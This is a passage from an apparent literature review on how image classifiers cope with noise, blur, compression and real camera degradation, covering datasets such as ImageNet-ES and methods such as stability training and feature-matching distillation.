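The result is a poor guide to how a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet would perform. Answering spatial questions is a different task from naming objects, and the eight-billion-parameter model was trained on a vast range of pictures before any fine-tuning. Those pictures may well have included blurred, dark and compressed photographs.

### Chains in the order of a camera

Training on realistic chains would be more practical if a program could work out which corruptions an image contains. Mason's modular network had to be given that information. *No Frames, Just Frequencies* (Corti, Becker and Saukh, 2026) describes a system for smart glasses that tries to work it out. The glasses reduce each camera frame to a summary of its spatial frequencies, at most 832 bytes long, and send it to a phone or another nearby computer. A small network there estimates which corruptions are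 present and how strong they are. The computer then applies the same chain to clean, labelled photographs, trains a copy of the classifier on them, and sends the changed weights back to the glasses.

The chains follow the order in which degradations arise on the way from scene to file.

| Stage | Possible corruptions |
|---|---|
| Weather | brightness |
| Blur | defocus, Gaussian blur |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, speckle, impulse |
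| Digital | saturation, pixelation, contrast |

Each stage applies either no corruption or one corruption at one of two severities. This gives 3 × 5 × 9 × 7 = 945 possible chains, including the one with no corruption. Corti and colleagues tested 63 of them on three ImageNet classifiers with about five million parameters each. Training changed only the first block of layers and the scale and shift settings of the normalisation layers. The training and test photographs were different.

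Training on the estimated chain raised the average accuracy of ConvNeXtV2-Femto, a small convolutional network, from 37.99% to 59.34%. Training on the true chain raised it to 60.91%, so mistakes in identifying the corruptions lowered accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points. The other two classifiers, a transformer and a hybrid, also achieved more than 93% of the gain from training on the true chain. The summary must be detailed enough to estimate the chain. When the glasses computed the summary from a frame shrunk to 28 pixels across, accuracy on some chains ended up lower than before training.

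The 21-point gain shows that a small network can learn to handle several corruptions at once, and that much of the accuracy lost to compound degradations can be recovered. It isn't evidence of transfer, because the system restarts from the original weights for each chain of corruptions and trains on close imitations of the test images. This produces a specialist for each of the 63 chains, like the networks that Dodge and Karam trained separately for noise and blur.

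The study also doesn't compare these networks with ones trained on Gaussian noise alone, or on the corruptions one at a time, so we don't know how much the chains themselves contribute. A network trained on blur and noise only in separate images might have recovered part of the same gain. The chains don't include JPEG compression either, although most cameras and phones apply it last. Corti and colleagues expect trouble with corruptions outside their list, such as fog and motion blur. The system would train the classifier on the most similar chain available, and if the match is poor, they expect accuracy to fall below that of the untouched network.

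## Photographs degraded by real cameras and conditions

Corti and colleagues arranged their corruptions in the order a camera would cause them, but applied them to finished photographs, whereas a real camera degrades an image while forming it. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) divide that process into four steps in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*.

1. Light travels from the scene to the lens. Dim light leaves little to record, and dust or smoke scatters it. Poor focus blurs the image, and so does movement while the shutter is open.
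2. The sensor turns the light into an electrical signal. A slower shutter or a wider aperture (the lens opening) lets in more light, but the first risks motion blur and the second leaves less of the scene in focus. A higher ISO setting makes the sensor more sensitive, which brightens the picture but may add noise.
3. The camera's processor reduces noise and adjusts white balance and colour.
4. The camera creates the final image, which it usually compresses and saves as a JPEG.

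The third step cannot restore what the sensor failed to record. If strong light saturates part of the sensor, that part of the picture is plain white, and no later processing can recover what was there.

### How sensor noise differs from added Gaussian noise

Light arrives as separate photons, so the number that reaches a pixel varies by chance. If the average is N, the standard deviation is √N. Suppose full brightness corresponds to 10,000 photons. In good light, a pale area at 64% brightness collects 6,400 ± 80 photons, and a dark area at 4% collects 400 ± 20. With a hundredth of the light, the counts fall to 64 ± 8 and 4 ± 2. Raising the ISO restores the brightness but also amplifies the noise, to σ = 0.08 in the pale area and 0.02 in the dark one, where full brightness is 1. The noise is therefore larger in brighter areas, whereas Gaussian noise augmentation uses the same σ everywhere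 in the image.

Part of this difference disappears before the picture reaches a classifier, because cameras brighten dark tones with a curve that is roughly a square root. At brightness s the slope of that curve is 1/(2√s), which is 0.625 for the pale area and 2.5 for the dark one. Multiplying the noise by the slope gives about σ = 0.05 in both areas. In this idealised calculation, which ignores noise from the electronics, Gaussian noise with a single σ imitates photon noise in a finished picture fairly well.

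Gaussian noise matches the texture of real camera noise less well. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which spreads each error over a small area. Noise reduction then smooths the grain, and JPEG compression alters it again. Jang's results suggest that training on fine, independent grain may therefore help less with camera noise. Badly exposed photographs also have faults that noise augmentation does not imitate, such as lost detail in shadows and highlights.

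### ImageNet-ES: photographs of a screen

Baek and colleagues built the ImageNet-ES dataset by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographing them with the ceiling lamps on and off. Under each lighting condition, they used 64 manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture for the 1,000 pictures in the validation set and 27 for the 1,000 in the test set. They also took five shots of each picture with automatic exposure under each condition, for a total of 202,000 photographs.

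The camera settings in the test set change the brightness by a factor of about 160,000. The slowest shutter (a quarter of a second) admits 250 times as much light as the fastest, the widest aperture admits about ten times as much as the narrowest, and the highest ISO is 64 times the lowest. As a result, some of the photographs retain almost nothing of the picture. The subject was flat and motionless, so there was no movement for a slow shutter to smear and no background for a wide aperture to put out of focus. ImageNet-ES therefore mainly tests exposure and sensor noise, and tests very little real blur.

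The table gives accuracy in percent. "Best setting" means the manual setting with the highest accuracy. The second ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

| Network | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
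| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The augmented ResNet-50 beat the ordinary one by 21 points with automatic exposure but by only four at the best setting. The augmentations may not account for all of this improvement, because Baek and colleagues list the augmented network as also trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

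Using the best camera setting instead of automatic exposure raised accuracy by 9.9 to 47.9 points. With the best setting, EfficientNet-B0 (five million parameters) was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h (632 million) was with automatic exposure. But no single setting suits every situation. Switching the lamps on or off with the same manual setting changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points.

Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for most networks, which is surprising given how extreme some of the manual settings were. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers tune automatic exposure for human taste. The dark room may also have contributed, since a camera that measures a bright screen in black surroundings can easily overexpose the screen.

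### Training on the camera's own pictures

The same study tested whether training on real captures works better than digital augmentation. The group fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the original validation pictures, with cropping, resizing and flipping. In some runs, it replaced half of these images with photographs from the validation set, leaving out those too distorted to identify. "Basic" augmentation below means colour changes, solarisation and posterisation, and "advanced" adds DeepAugment and AugMix.

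| Digital augmentation | Camera captures | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Basic | No | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Advanced | No | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| None | Yes | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Basic | Yes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Advanced | Yes | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Advanced augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not improve it on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on captured photographs raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by less than one point on ImageNet-C. A developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would have picked the wrong training method for this camera.

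But training on the captures had an advantage, because the same camera took the training and test photographs in the same room, from the same screen. Only the pictures and the exact settings differed, so the gain is more like the gain from training on the test corruption than like transfer to a new one. The experiment also used just 1,000 original pictures, which may be too few for DeepAugment and AugMix to work properly. That could explain why they failed here, although the fully trained network with the same augmentations did well on ImageNet-ES. Neither experiment includes a network trained on Gaussian noise or JPEG compression alone.

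### The successor without a glowing screen

A screen emits its own light, so room lighting affects it much less than it affects an ordinary object. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* with ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of 192,000 photographs of 1,000 pictures displayed as non-luminous objects under six lighting conditions. It has the same 27 manual camera settings as the earlier test set.

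The 2025 paper also introduces a method called Lens, which photographs the scene once with each of several camera settings and keeps the photograph that the classifier is most confident about:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \max_{c}\; \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_p)\big)_c$$

Here $x_p$ is the photograph taken with setting p, and c runs over the possible labels. The method needs no labels and no training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-ES Diverse. The last column gives the accuracy from using the right answer to choose the best setting for each picture.

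| Network | Automatic exposure | Random setting | Lens | Best setting per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 43.3 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 36.2 | 23.6 | 65.1 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 48.8 | 69.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 21.8 | 14.0 | 45.9 | 66.9 |
| SwinV2-B | 30.8 | 18.5 | 55.3 | 74.6 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 45.5 | 29.3 | 74.4 | 87.9 |
| DINOv2-g | 62.8 | 35.3 | 82.9 | 92.8 |

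Every network did much worse than on the glowing screen, and this time automatic exposure beat a random setting. The augmented ResNet-50 scored about twice as high as the ordinary one with automatic exposure, and still led by almost 22 points with Lens. Training and camera control therefore seem to solve partly different problems. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of camera control, because a network gets 27 attempts at each picture and needs only one to be right, even by luck. On the original ImageNet-ES, this scoring method gave ResNet-50 92.4%, more than its 86.0% on the undamaged pictures.

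Taking all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds. Baek and colleagues cut this to 0.16 seconds by using only the 18 fastest settings, and describe accuracy as maintained. That holds for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-ES (73.8% against 73.7%), but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES Diverse fell from 34.6% to 25.1%. Fast shutters let in little light, which matters more when the subject does not emit light.

Digital changes were also a poor substitute for different exposures in a test of CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added random changes of hue, saturation and brightness to the image copies used by seven methods that adapt such a network to each test image. Accuracy fell in 13 of 14 comparisons. The paper's own method instead takes photographs at several camera settings, keeps those whose internal features most resemble those of ordinary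 ImageNet pictures, and takes a vote among the confident predictions that remain. It reached 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on its successor, compared with 49.0% and 37.7% for plain CLIP with automatic exposure. The digital changes were made at test time, so the result is only indirect evidence about augmentation during training.

### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on how networks trained on noise or JPEG compression alone perform on unmodified images. The researchers tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. A "distribution shift" is any systematic difference between training and test images. They call a shift synthetic if it comes from altering existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified.

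More accurate networks usually do better on shifted images too, so a raw score mixes robustness with general quality. Taori and colleagues separate the two by plotting 78 ordinary networks, with accuracy on the standard test set on one axis and accuracy on the shifted set on the other. After a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, the points lie close to a straight line. This line gives the expected accuracy β on the shifted set for any standard accuracy. Effective robustness is the amount by which a network f exceeds it:

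$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose one network scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, while another scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts shifted-set accuracies of 68% and 78%, the first network has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −2, although the second is more accurate on both sets.

A training method can also raise ρ merely by lowering standard accuracy faster than shifted accuracy. The group therefore adds relative robustness, τ, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network trained without the method. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive. Adversarial training shows why both are necessary. On a test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate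 than an ordinary ResNet-50.

The group trained several ResNet-50s from random weights for 120 passes, each on one or more ImageNet-C corruptions with the severity drawn at random. The next table shows those trained on noise and JPEG. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The YouTube frames are single video frames from YTBB-Robust.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over corruptions | ρ, ImageNetV2 | ρ, YouTube frames | τ, YouTube frames |
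|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | +0.2 | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| JPEG | 73.6 | 41.8 | −0.2 | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7 | 51.8 | +0.1 | +4.8 | +5.0 |

On ImageNetV2, training on noise or JPEG-compressed images produced little or no effective robustness. On the YouTube frames both helped, and JPEG training helped more. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open and stress that the gains were not consistent across natural shifts. One plausible explanation is that online video is heavily compressed, which damages its frames in a similar way to JPEG. The evidence is limited because the YouTube set has only 2,530 images, its categories match ImageNet's poorly, and ordinary networks follow the trend line less closely on it than on ImageNetV2.

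The research on compression lacked evidence on whether JPEG training helps with other kinds of corruption, and the corruption averages count against broad transfer. JPEG training slightly lowered average accuracy over all 38 corruption tests, even though JPEG is one of them. If accuracy on JPEG images rose, as one would expect, average accuracy on the others must have fallen. The result may not apply to training that keeps some images clean, since this network also lost 2.5 points of accuracy on clean images.

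### Which natural shifts resemble corruptions

Taori and colleagues also tested whether networks with high effective robustness to artificial corruptions have it on natural shifts too. The table gives Pearson correlations across the networks that had special training or extra data. The noise, JPEG and fog figures are for corruptions applied in memory.

| Natural test | What changes | All corruptions | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Fog |
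|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoint, rotation and background | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-Vid, single frames | Video instead of photographs | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| YouTube, single frames | Video instead of photographs | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.07 |
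| ImageNet-Vid, worst nearby frame | Small changes between frames | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.59 |
| YouTube, worst nearby frame | Small changes between frames | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

The group concludes that robustness to artificial corruptions is at most a weak guide to natural robustness. That fairly summarises the whole table, but it is weak evidence against noise augmentation, because the first three tests change what the photographs show or how they were selected. A chair lying on its side in a bathroom is hard to recognise even in a perfect photograph, and there is no reason to expect training on grain to help. Video frames are the closest match in the table to degraded images, because they often contain motion blur and compression, and their correlations are clearly positive.

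Those correlations do not show that training on a corruption causes the benefit. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly with results on several natural tests than robustness to noise did, yet networks trained on those two corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness on new photographs. Adversarially trained networks probably account for much of the high correlation on the worst nearby frames. Only training on larger and more varied collections helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always work.

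### Real blur, artworks and shopfronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues dispute that artificial and natural robustness are separate. They built a set of 1,000 photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes, called Real Blurry Images, by searching Flickr for a class name and the word "blurry". They report that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and that DeepAugment combined with AugMix had the lowest error. They conclude that ImageNet-C can track performance on real corruptions.

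This is the most direct support for artificial benchmarks, because blur occurs in real photographs and ImageNet-C includes artificial blur. However, it covers only one kind of degradation, and the gains it reports come mostly from varied augmentations such as AugMix. Rusak's training with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on artificial defocus by eight points and on motion blur by four, so noise training could plausibly also help a little on real blur.

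Noise training helped only modestly on the group's other tests. Training on speckle noise lowered the error on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions, from 63.9% to 62.1%. AugMix lowered it to 58.9%, and DeepAugment with AugMix to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues confirm that the combination has high effective robustness on this set (11.2 points). Augmentation can therefore help with a change of content if the texture also changes, because networks that depend less on texture classify toys and paintings more accurately.

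Another test used shopfronts from Google Street View, with training images from North America. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of images similar to the training set, 28.6% of images from an older camera and 56.7% of images from France. Adding speckle noise to the training images raised all three error rates by about one percentage point. The older camera added only 1.4 points of error, so there was little for noise training to correct, and French shops look different because of their architecture. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped on every shift.

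### Choosing and building better artificial tests

An artificial benchmark may also predict natural robustness poorly because it contains the wrong mixture of corruptions. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) uses an overlapping score to sort 40 corruptions into six categories, so that training on one corruption tends to help with others in its category. Five categories roughly cover spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artifacts and colour, and the sixth is mixed.

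They then drew thousands of small benchmarks at random from these categories. For 21 networks, they compared the average drop in accuracy on each benchmark with the drop on five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. The average correlation was 0.668 for benchmarks with six corruptions from two categories, 0.716 for six corruptions from six categories, and 0.748 for three corruptions from each category. Neither ImageNet-C nor the related ImageNet-P exceeded 0.702, though both predicted results on ImageNetV2 better than the new selections did. The correlation also dropped, from 0.740 to 0.680, as a few categories came to dominate twelve-corruption benchmarks.

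This is another reason to distrust a score that depends heavily on noise. But the correlations look higher than those of Taori and colleagues partly because the two groups measure different things. Laugros and colleagues use the plain drop in accuracy and state that their networks have similar clean accuracy. Yet those networks range from ResNet-18, which scores 69.8% in Taori's tests, to a ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures, which scores 84.2%, so general quality may explain part of the correlation. All five natural image sets also change content or style. The study therefore does not establish which artificial corruptions best predict accuracy on grainy, dark or compressed photographs.

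Another way to improve artificial tests is to make each corruption behave more like the real one. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) do this in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* by using the distance of each part of the scene from the camera. Real fog multiplies contrast by $e^{-\beta d}$ at distance d, where β is the density of the fog. If an object 10 metres away keeps 80% of its contrast, a house 50 metres away keeps only 0.8⁵, or 33%. The fog in ImageNet-C does not depend on distance, so it covers a nearby dog as thickly as the hills behind it. Noise-trained networks lost accuracy in that artificial fog, but they might lose less in real fog when the object is close to the camera. Testing them on depth-based fog and on photographs taken in real fog would show whether they do.

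## Teaching a pretrained model to match its clean-image features

In noise augmentation, the network's only target is the label. Feature matching uses a trained network's features for the clean photograph as the target, and the network has to produce the same features from a noisy copy of that photograph. Ehrlich's task-targeted artifact correction had a similar target, but feature matching trains the classifier itself.

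### Stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, proposed an early form of the idea. For a clean image x and a copy x′ with Gaussian noise, their loss is

$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second, weighted by α, measures the distance between the network's outputs for the two images. For a classifier, this distance is $-\sum_j P(y_j|x)\log P(y_j|x')$, where j runs over the labels. Suppose a network gives a clean picture of a fox a 70% chance of being a fox and a 30% chance of being a dog. Noise augmentation pushes the prediction for the noisy copy towards 100% fox. The stability term pushes it towards the same 70 and 30, so the network doesn't have to be more certain about the noisy picture than about the clean one.

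The group applied the usual loss only to clean images because noise augmentation had harmed another of its networks, which ranks pictures by similarity. That network's score fell from 7,312 to 6,300 with noise of σ = 0.1 and to 5,065 with σ = 0.2. For classification, the group fine-tuned only the last layers of an Inception network. Accuracy on JPEG images at quality 10 rose from 61.1% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the original images barely changed (77.8% to 77.9%). At quality 50, the gain was only 0.6 points.

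This is transfer, since training added noise but no compression. But Rusak and colleagues found that ordinary noise augmentation also helps with JPEG images, and Zheng's group did not test a classifier trained that way.

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared stability training directly with augmentation in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images from 200 ImageNet classes, then continued for ten passes with one method or the other. With Gaussian noise, augmenting every image worked better than stability training at σ = 0.05, the strength they considered realistic, but worse at other strengths. The results of augmentation also depended much more on the settings. Because stability training processes two images at each step, they also tried doubling the number of passes for augmentation, but this hardly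 improved the best augmented network.

The difference between stability training and data augmentation was larger on a distortion missing from training. Laermann and colleagues shrank training images to thumbnails, enlarged them again and tested the networks on JPEG images. The best augmented network scored nearly 10% below the untreated one, while stability training did no harm. Stability training with Gaussian noise also gave the method's best results on JPEG images, thumbnails and one kind of attack. It did not noticeably improve accuracy on rotated or shifted images.

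Neither study tested fog or low contrast. For small σ, the stability term also penalizes sensitivity to the input, so it could cause the same losses on fog and low contrast as the penalty that Kireev and colleagues tested. This is an inference from the formula.

### A clean teacher and a distorted student

Later methods use two copies of one pretrained network. The student copy is trained on distorted images to reproduce the features that the fixed teacher copy computes from the clean versions. *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations* (Ravula, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) did this with a ResNet-101 from CLIP, using a contrastive loss to match the features. Mason and colleagues later used the same kind of loss.

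*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) replaced CLIP with DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels. DINO divides a 224×224-pixel image into 196 square patches and computes a feature vector for each patch and another, the class token, for the whole image. The student has to match the teacher in three ways.

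1. **Global embedding.** The first loss is the squared distance between the two class tokens, $\lVert h_S^{\mathrm{cls}} - h_T^{\mathrm{cls}}\rVert^2$, with S for the student and T for the teacher.
2. **Patch features.** The second is the same distance for each patch, averaged over all patches. It is meant to preserve the layout of the image.
3. **Attention maps.** Attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the class token. The last layer has several sets of these weights, and the third loss compares each set with the teacher's.

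The total loss is $L = L_{\mathrm{cls}} + L_{\mathrm{patch}} + 50\,L_{\mathrm{attn}}$. The attention loss is multiplied by 50 because its values are much smaller than those of the other two losses.

Alexis and colleagues trained a separate student for each type and strength of distortion. The distortions were Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 or 9 pixels, and masking, which sets 75% or 90% of the pixels to zero. They first trained each student for 25 passes through about 130,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, without the labels, and then fine-tuned it with labels on images with the same distortion.

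The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 ImageNet classes. In each row, training and test images have the same distortion. The first column comes from Ravula's study and the others from Alexis's. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary training on labeled, distorted images.

| Distortion | ResNet-101, fine-tuned | CLIP, matched | DINO, fine-tuned | DINO, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 75.8 | 83.0 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
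| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 71.4 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Blur, 5 pixels | 76.4 | 84.7 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Blur, 9 pixels | 68.9 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| 75% of pixels masked | 75.7 | 86.3 | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| 90% of pixels masked | 74.1 | 83.9 | 78.3 | 81.9 |

Matching improved on ordinary fine-tuning of the same DINO network by 1.3 to 3.9 points, with larger gains at the higher strength of each distortion. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the student made 25 passes through distorted images before fine-tuning began. The study did not include a comparison network trained on labels for the same number of additional passes.

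Most of the gain came from the global embedding, as the next table shows. There was no version without it.

| Features matched | 90% masked | Noise, σ = 0.5 | Blur, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 81.2 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Global and patches | 81.9 | 84.4 | 83.7 |
| Global and attention | 81.4 | 83.9 | 83.8 |
| All three | 81.9 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

Removing the patch loss from the full method lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.7 points, and removing the attention loss lowered them by at most 0.2. Alexis and colleagues conclude that the three losses are complementary, but differences this small could easily arise between two training runs. The standard deviations they report, about 0.2 to 0.4 points, reflect only the variation from randomly distorting the test images.

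The formula may explain why attention matters so little. Attention weights are already proportions, but the method divides them by two and applies a softmax, which turns them into proportions again. If one patch has a weight of 0.10 and another 0.005, the ratio between them falls from 20 to $e^{(0.10-0.005)/2}$, or about 1.05. If the program follows the published formula, the loss compares two almost flat attention maps.

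The gains were much larger on some other image collections. On STL-10, which has 5,000 training photographs in ten classes, matching raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.1% under noise with σ = 0.5. On tumour detection in microscope images of tissue, it raised accuracy from 55.9% to 65.2% under the same noise. The students had already been trained on 130,000 distorted ImageNet pictures, while the ordinary DINO network had apparently not been exposed to the distortion before these collections. This could explain much of the difference on STL-10, but it seems less likely to explain the difference on the tissue images, because that collection has more than 450,000 of them.

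Matching without labels may also preserve features that fine-tuning destroys. Ravula and colleagues trained networks on noisy images from 100 ImageNet classes, froze them, and fitted a simple classifier on top of each for 100 other classes. The matched CLIP network scored 78.7% and the fine-tuned ResNet-101 scored 69.5%, even though the ResNet's pretraining had covered all 1,000 classes.

### The same method on small images

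Daultani, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Degraded Image Classification using Knowledge Distillation and Robust Data Augmentations*, tested a smaller version on JPEG compression, salt-and-pepper noise, blur and Gaussian noise. Their student learns from labels and the teacher's features at the same time. The feature loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the student's and teacher's features. The two models have the same architecture, and the teacher was trained only on the small image collection, with no large-scale pretraining.

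On CIFAR-100, the student averaged 76.1% accuracy over Gaussian noise from σ = 0 to about 0.2. Its accuracy fell from 81.8% at the weakest noise to 69.4% at the strongest. An ordinary network did best on clean images, with 84.1%. Plain training on degraded images beat the student at the lowest JPEG qualities and, on CIFAR-10, under the strongest blur. Training on compressed images can therefore be both simpler and more accurate when compression is strong.

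The student did better than the plain network in most other conditions, but its training also included erased patches and random changes of shape and colour, whereas the plain network had only crops and flips. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of these augmentations from that of the teacher.

### A noise curriculum for DINOv2

The methods described so far need a clean copy of each training image. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the case where every available image is noisy, as in some medical and astronomical collections. They trained DINOv2, the successor to DINO, from random weights instead of using the published model. They started with easier images and moved on to harder ones, a schedule called a curriculum.

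1. A denoising network learns from the noisy images alone. The program splits each image into two smaller ones made of neighbouring pixels, and the denoiser learns to predict one from the other. It can predict the picture but not the independent noise.
2. DINOv2 trains on the denoised images, for 140 passes in the standard version.
3. DINOv2 then trains on the original noisy images for 60 passes, with the learning rate reset to its starting schedule.
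4. For strong noise, a frozen copy of the network from step 2 serves as an anchor. It receives the denoised image, and the student, which receives the noisy one, has to match its outputs as well as those of DINOv2's usual teacher.

After training, a developer can discard the denoiser. The main alternative denoises every image first, both in training and in use, which makes classification slower. To compare the methods, Lu and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its features. The table shows percent accuracy on images with the same noise as in training. A dash means the group's published tables give no figure.

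| Images and passes | σ | Noisy images only | Curriculum | Curriculum and anchor | Denoising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes, 200 | 0.2 | 65.0 | 72.8 | – | 71.8 |
| | 0.39 | 55.4 | 68.1 | – | 69.0 |
| | 1.0 | 35.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| 100 classes, 1,000 | 0.2 | 76.5 | 78.1 | – | 78.2 |
| | 0.39 | 71.6 | 73.6 | – | 74.4 |
| | 1.0 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| All of ImageNet, 100 | 0.39 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
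| | 1.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 57.2 |

With 200 passes, the curriculum added 8 to 13 points and came close to denoising the images first, except at σ = 1.0, where people can hardly recognise many of the pictures. The anchor closed most of the remaining gap. With 1,000 passes, the curriculum's advantage shrank to about two points, and on the full ImageNet at σ = 0.39 it almost disappeared. Much of the benefit therefore comes from faster learning. The curriculum is most useful under extreme noise and to developers with few images or little computing time. The anchor's figures on the full ImageNet are slightly uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 71.5% and 54.9%.

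The order of training and the reset both contribute. Training on denoised images and then noisy ones, without a reset, gave nearly twice the improvement of a reset alone, and combining the two gave more than the sum of their separate improvements. The anchor has to come from the same training run as the student. A teacher trained separately on the same denoised images added only 1.1 points at a low weight and lowered accuracy at a high one, because two separately trained networks can produce quite different features for the same image.

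On clean test images, the curriculum did slightly better than denoising first in most comparisons. After training on ImageNet with σ = 1.0, the anchored network scored 65.6% and the network trained on denoised images scored 64.1%. Lu and colleagues suggest that denoising removes some useful information. A DINOv2 trained on clean images from the start reached 79.0%, so training on noisy images still lowered accuracy considerably.

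### Distortions outside the training set

These methods have rarely been tested on types of distortion that were not used in training. The clearest such tests, of stability training on JPEG images, gave good results. Alexis's and Ravula's student networks outperformed fine-tuned networks when the distortion was stronger than in training, for example with noise up to σ = 0.5 after training at 0.1 to 0.3, but the type of distortion stayed the same. Ravula and colleagues state that their method needs some advance knowledge of the type, because the teacher's features become much harder to match when the type changes drastically. Lu's group tested networks on Gaussian, shot and speckle noise, but each network only on the type it was trained with.

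There is little reason to expect a student trained on noise to cope with fog, because its loss only rewards matching the teacher's features on noisy images. To recover those features, the student probably has to rely more on coarse structure, as noise-trained classifiers do, so it could have the same trouble with fog. A practical advantage of matching is that the target stays the same whatever the distortion, so a single student could in principle train on many distortions at once. Alexis and colleagues leave this to future work, as do Daultani and colleagues.

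None of the six studies tested a network on a deliberate mixture of corruptions. Lu's group came closest by adding noise before resizing the images, because resizing blends the noise of neighbouring pixels and changes its strength from picture to picture. Mason's results suggest that a student could match its teacher on noisy images and on blurred images but still fail on an image that is both noisy and blurred.

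None of these studies used photographs degraded by a camera, either. Alexis's aerial and tissue images are real, but the noise and blur on them are artificial. Lu and colleagues say they used synthetic noise because large labelled collections of noisy images are scarce. ImageNet-ES has too few different pictures for pretraining, but enough labelled photographs for a test.

### What the pretrained network contributes

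A student trained to match clean-image features starts from a pretrained network, so its accuracy depends on the pretraining as well as the distortion training. Ravula's comparison does not separate these effects. The student started from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, while the fine-tuned ResNet-101 had been trained only on ImageNet. In Ravula's tests, the student led by 4.8 to 8.9 points on blur and on noise with σ of 0.3 or more. When Alexis and colleagues started both networks from DINO, the lead on the same distortions was only 1.3 to 3.9 points. Part of Ravula's larger lead therefore probably came from CLIP, although DINO's higher accuracy also left less room for improvement.

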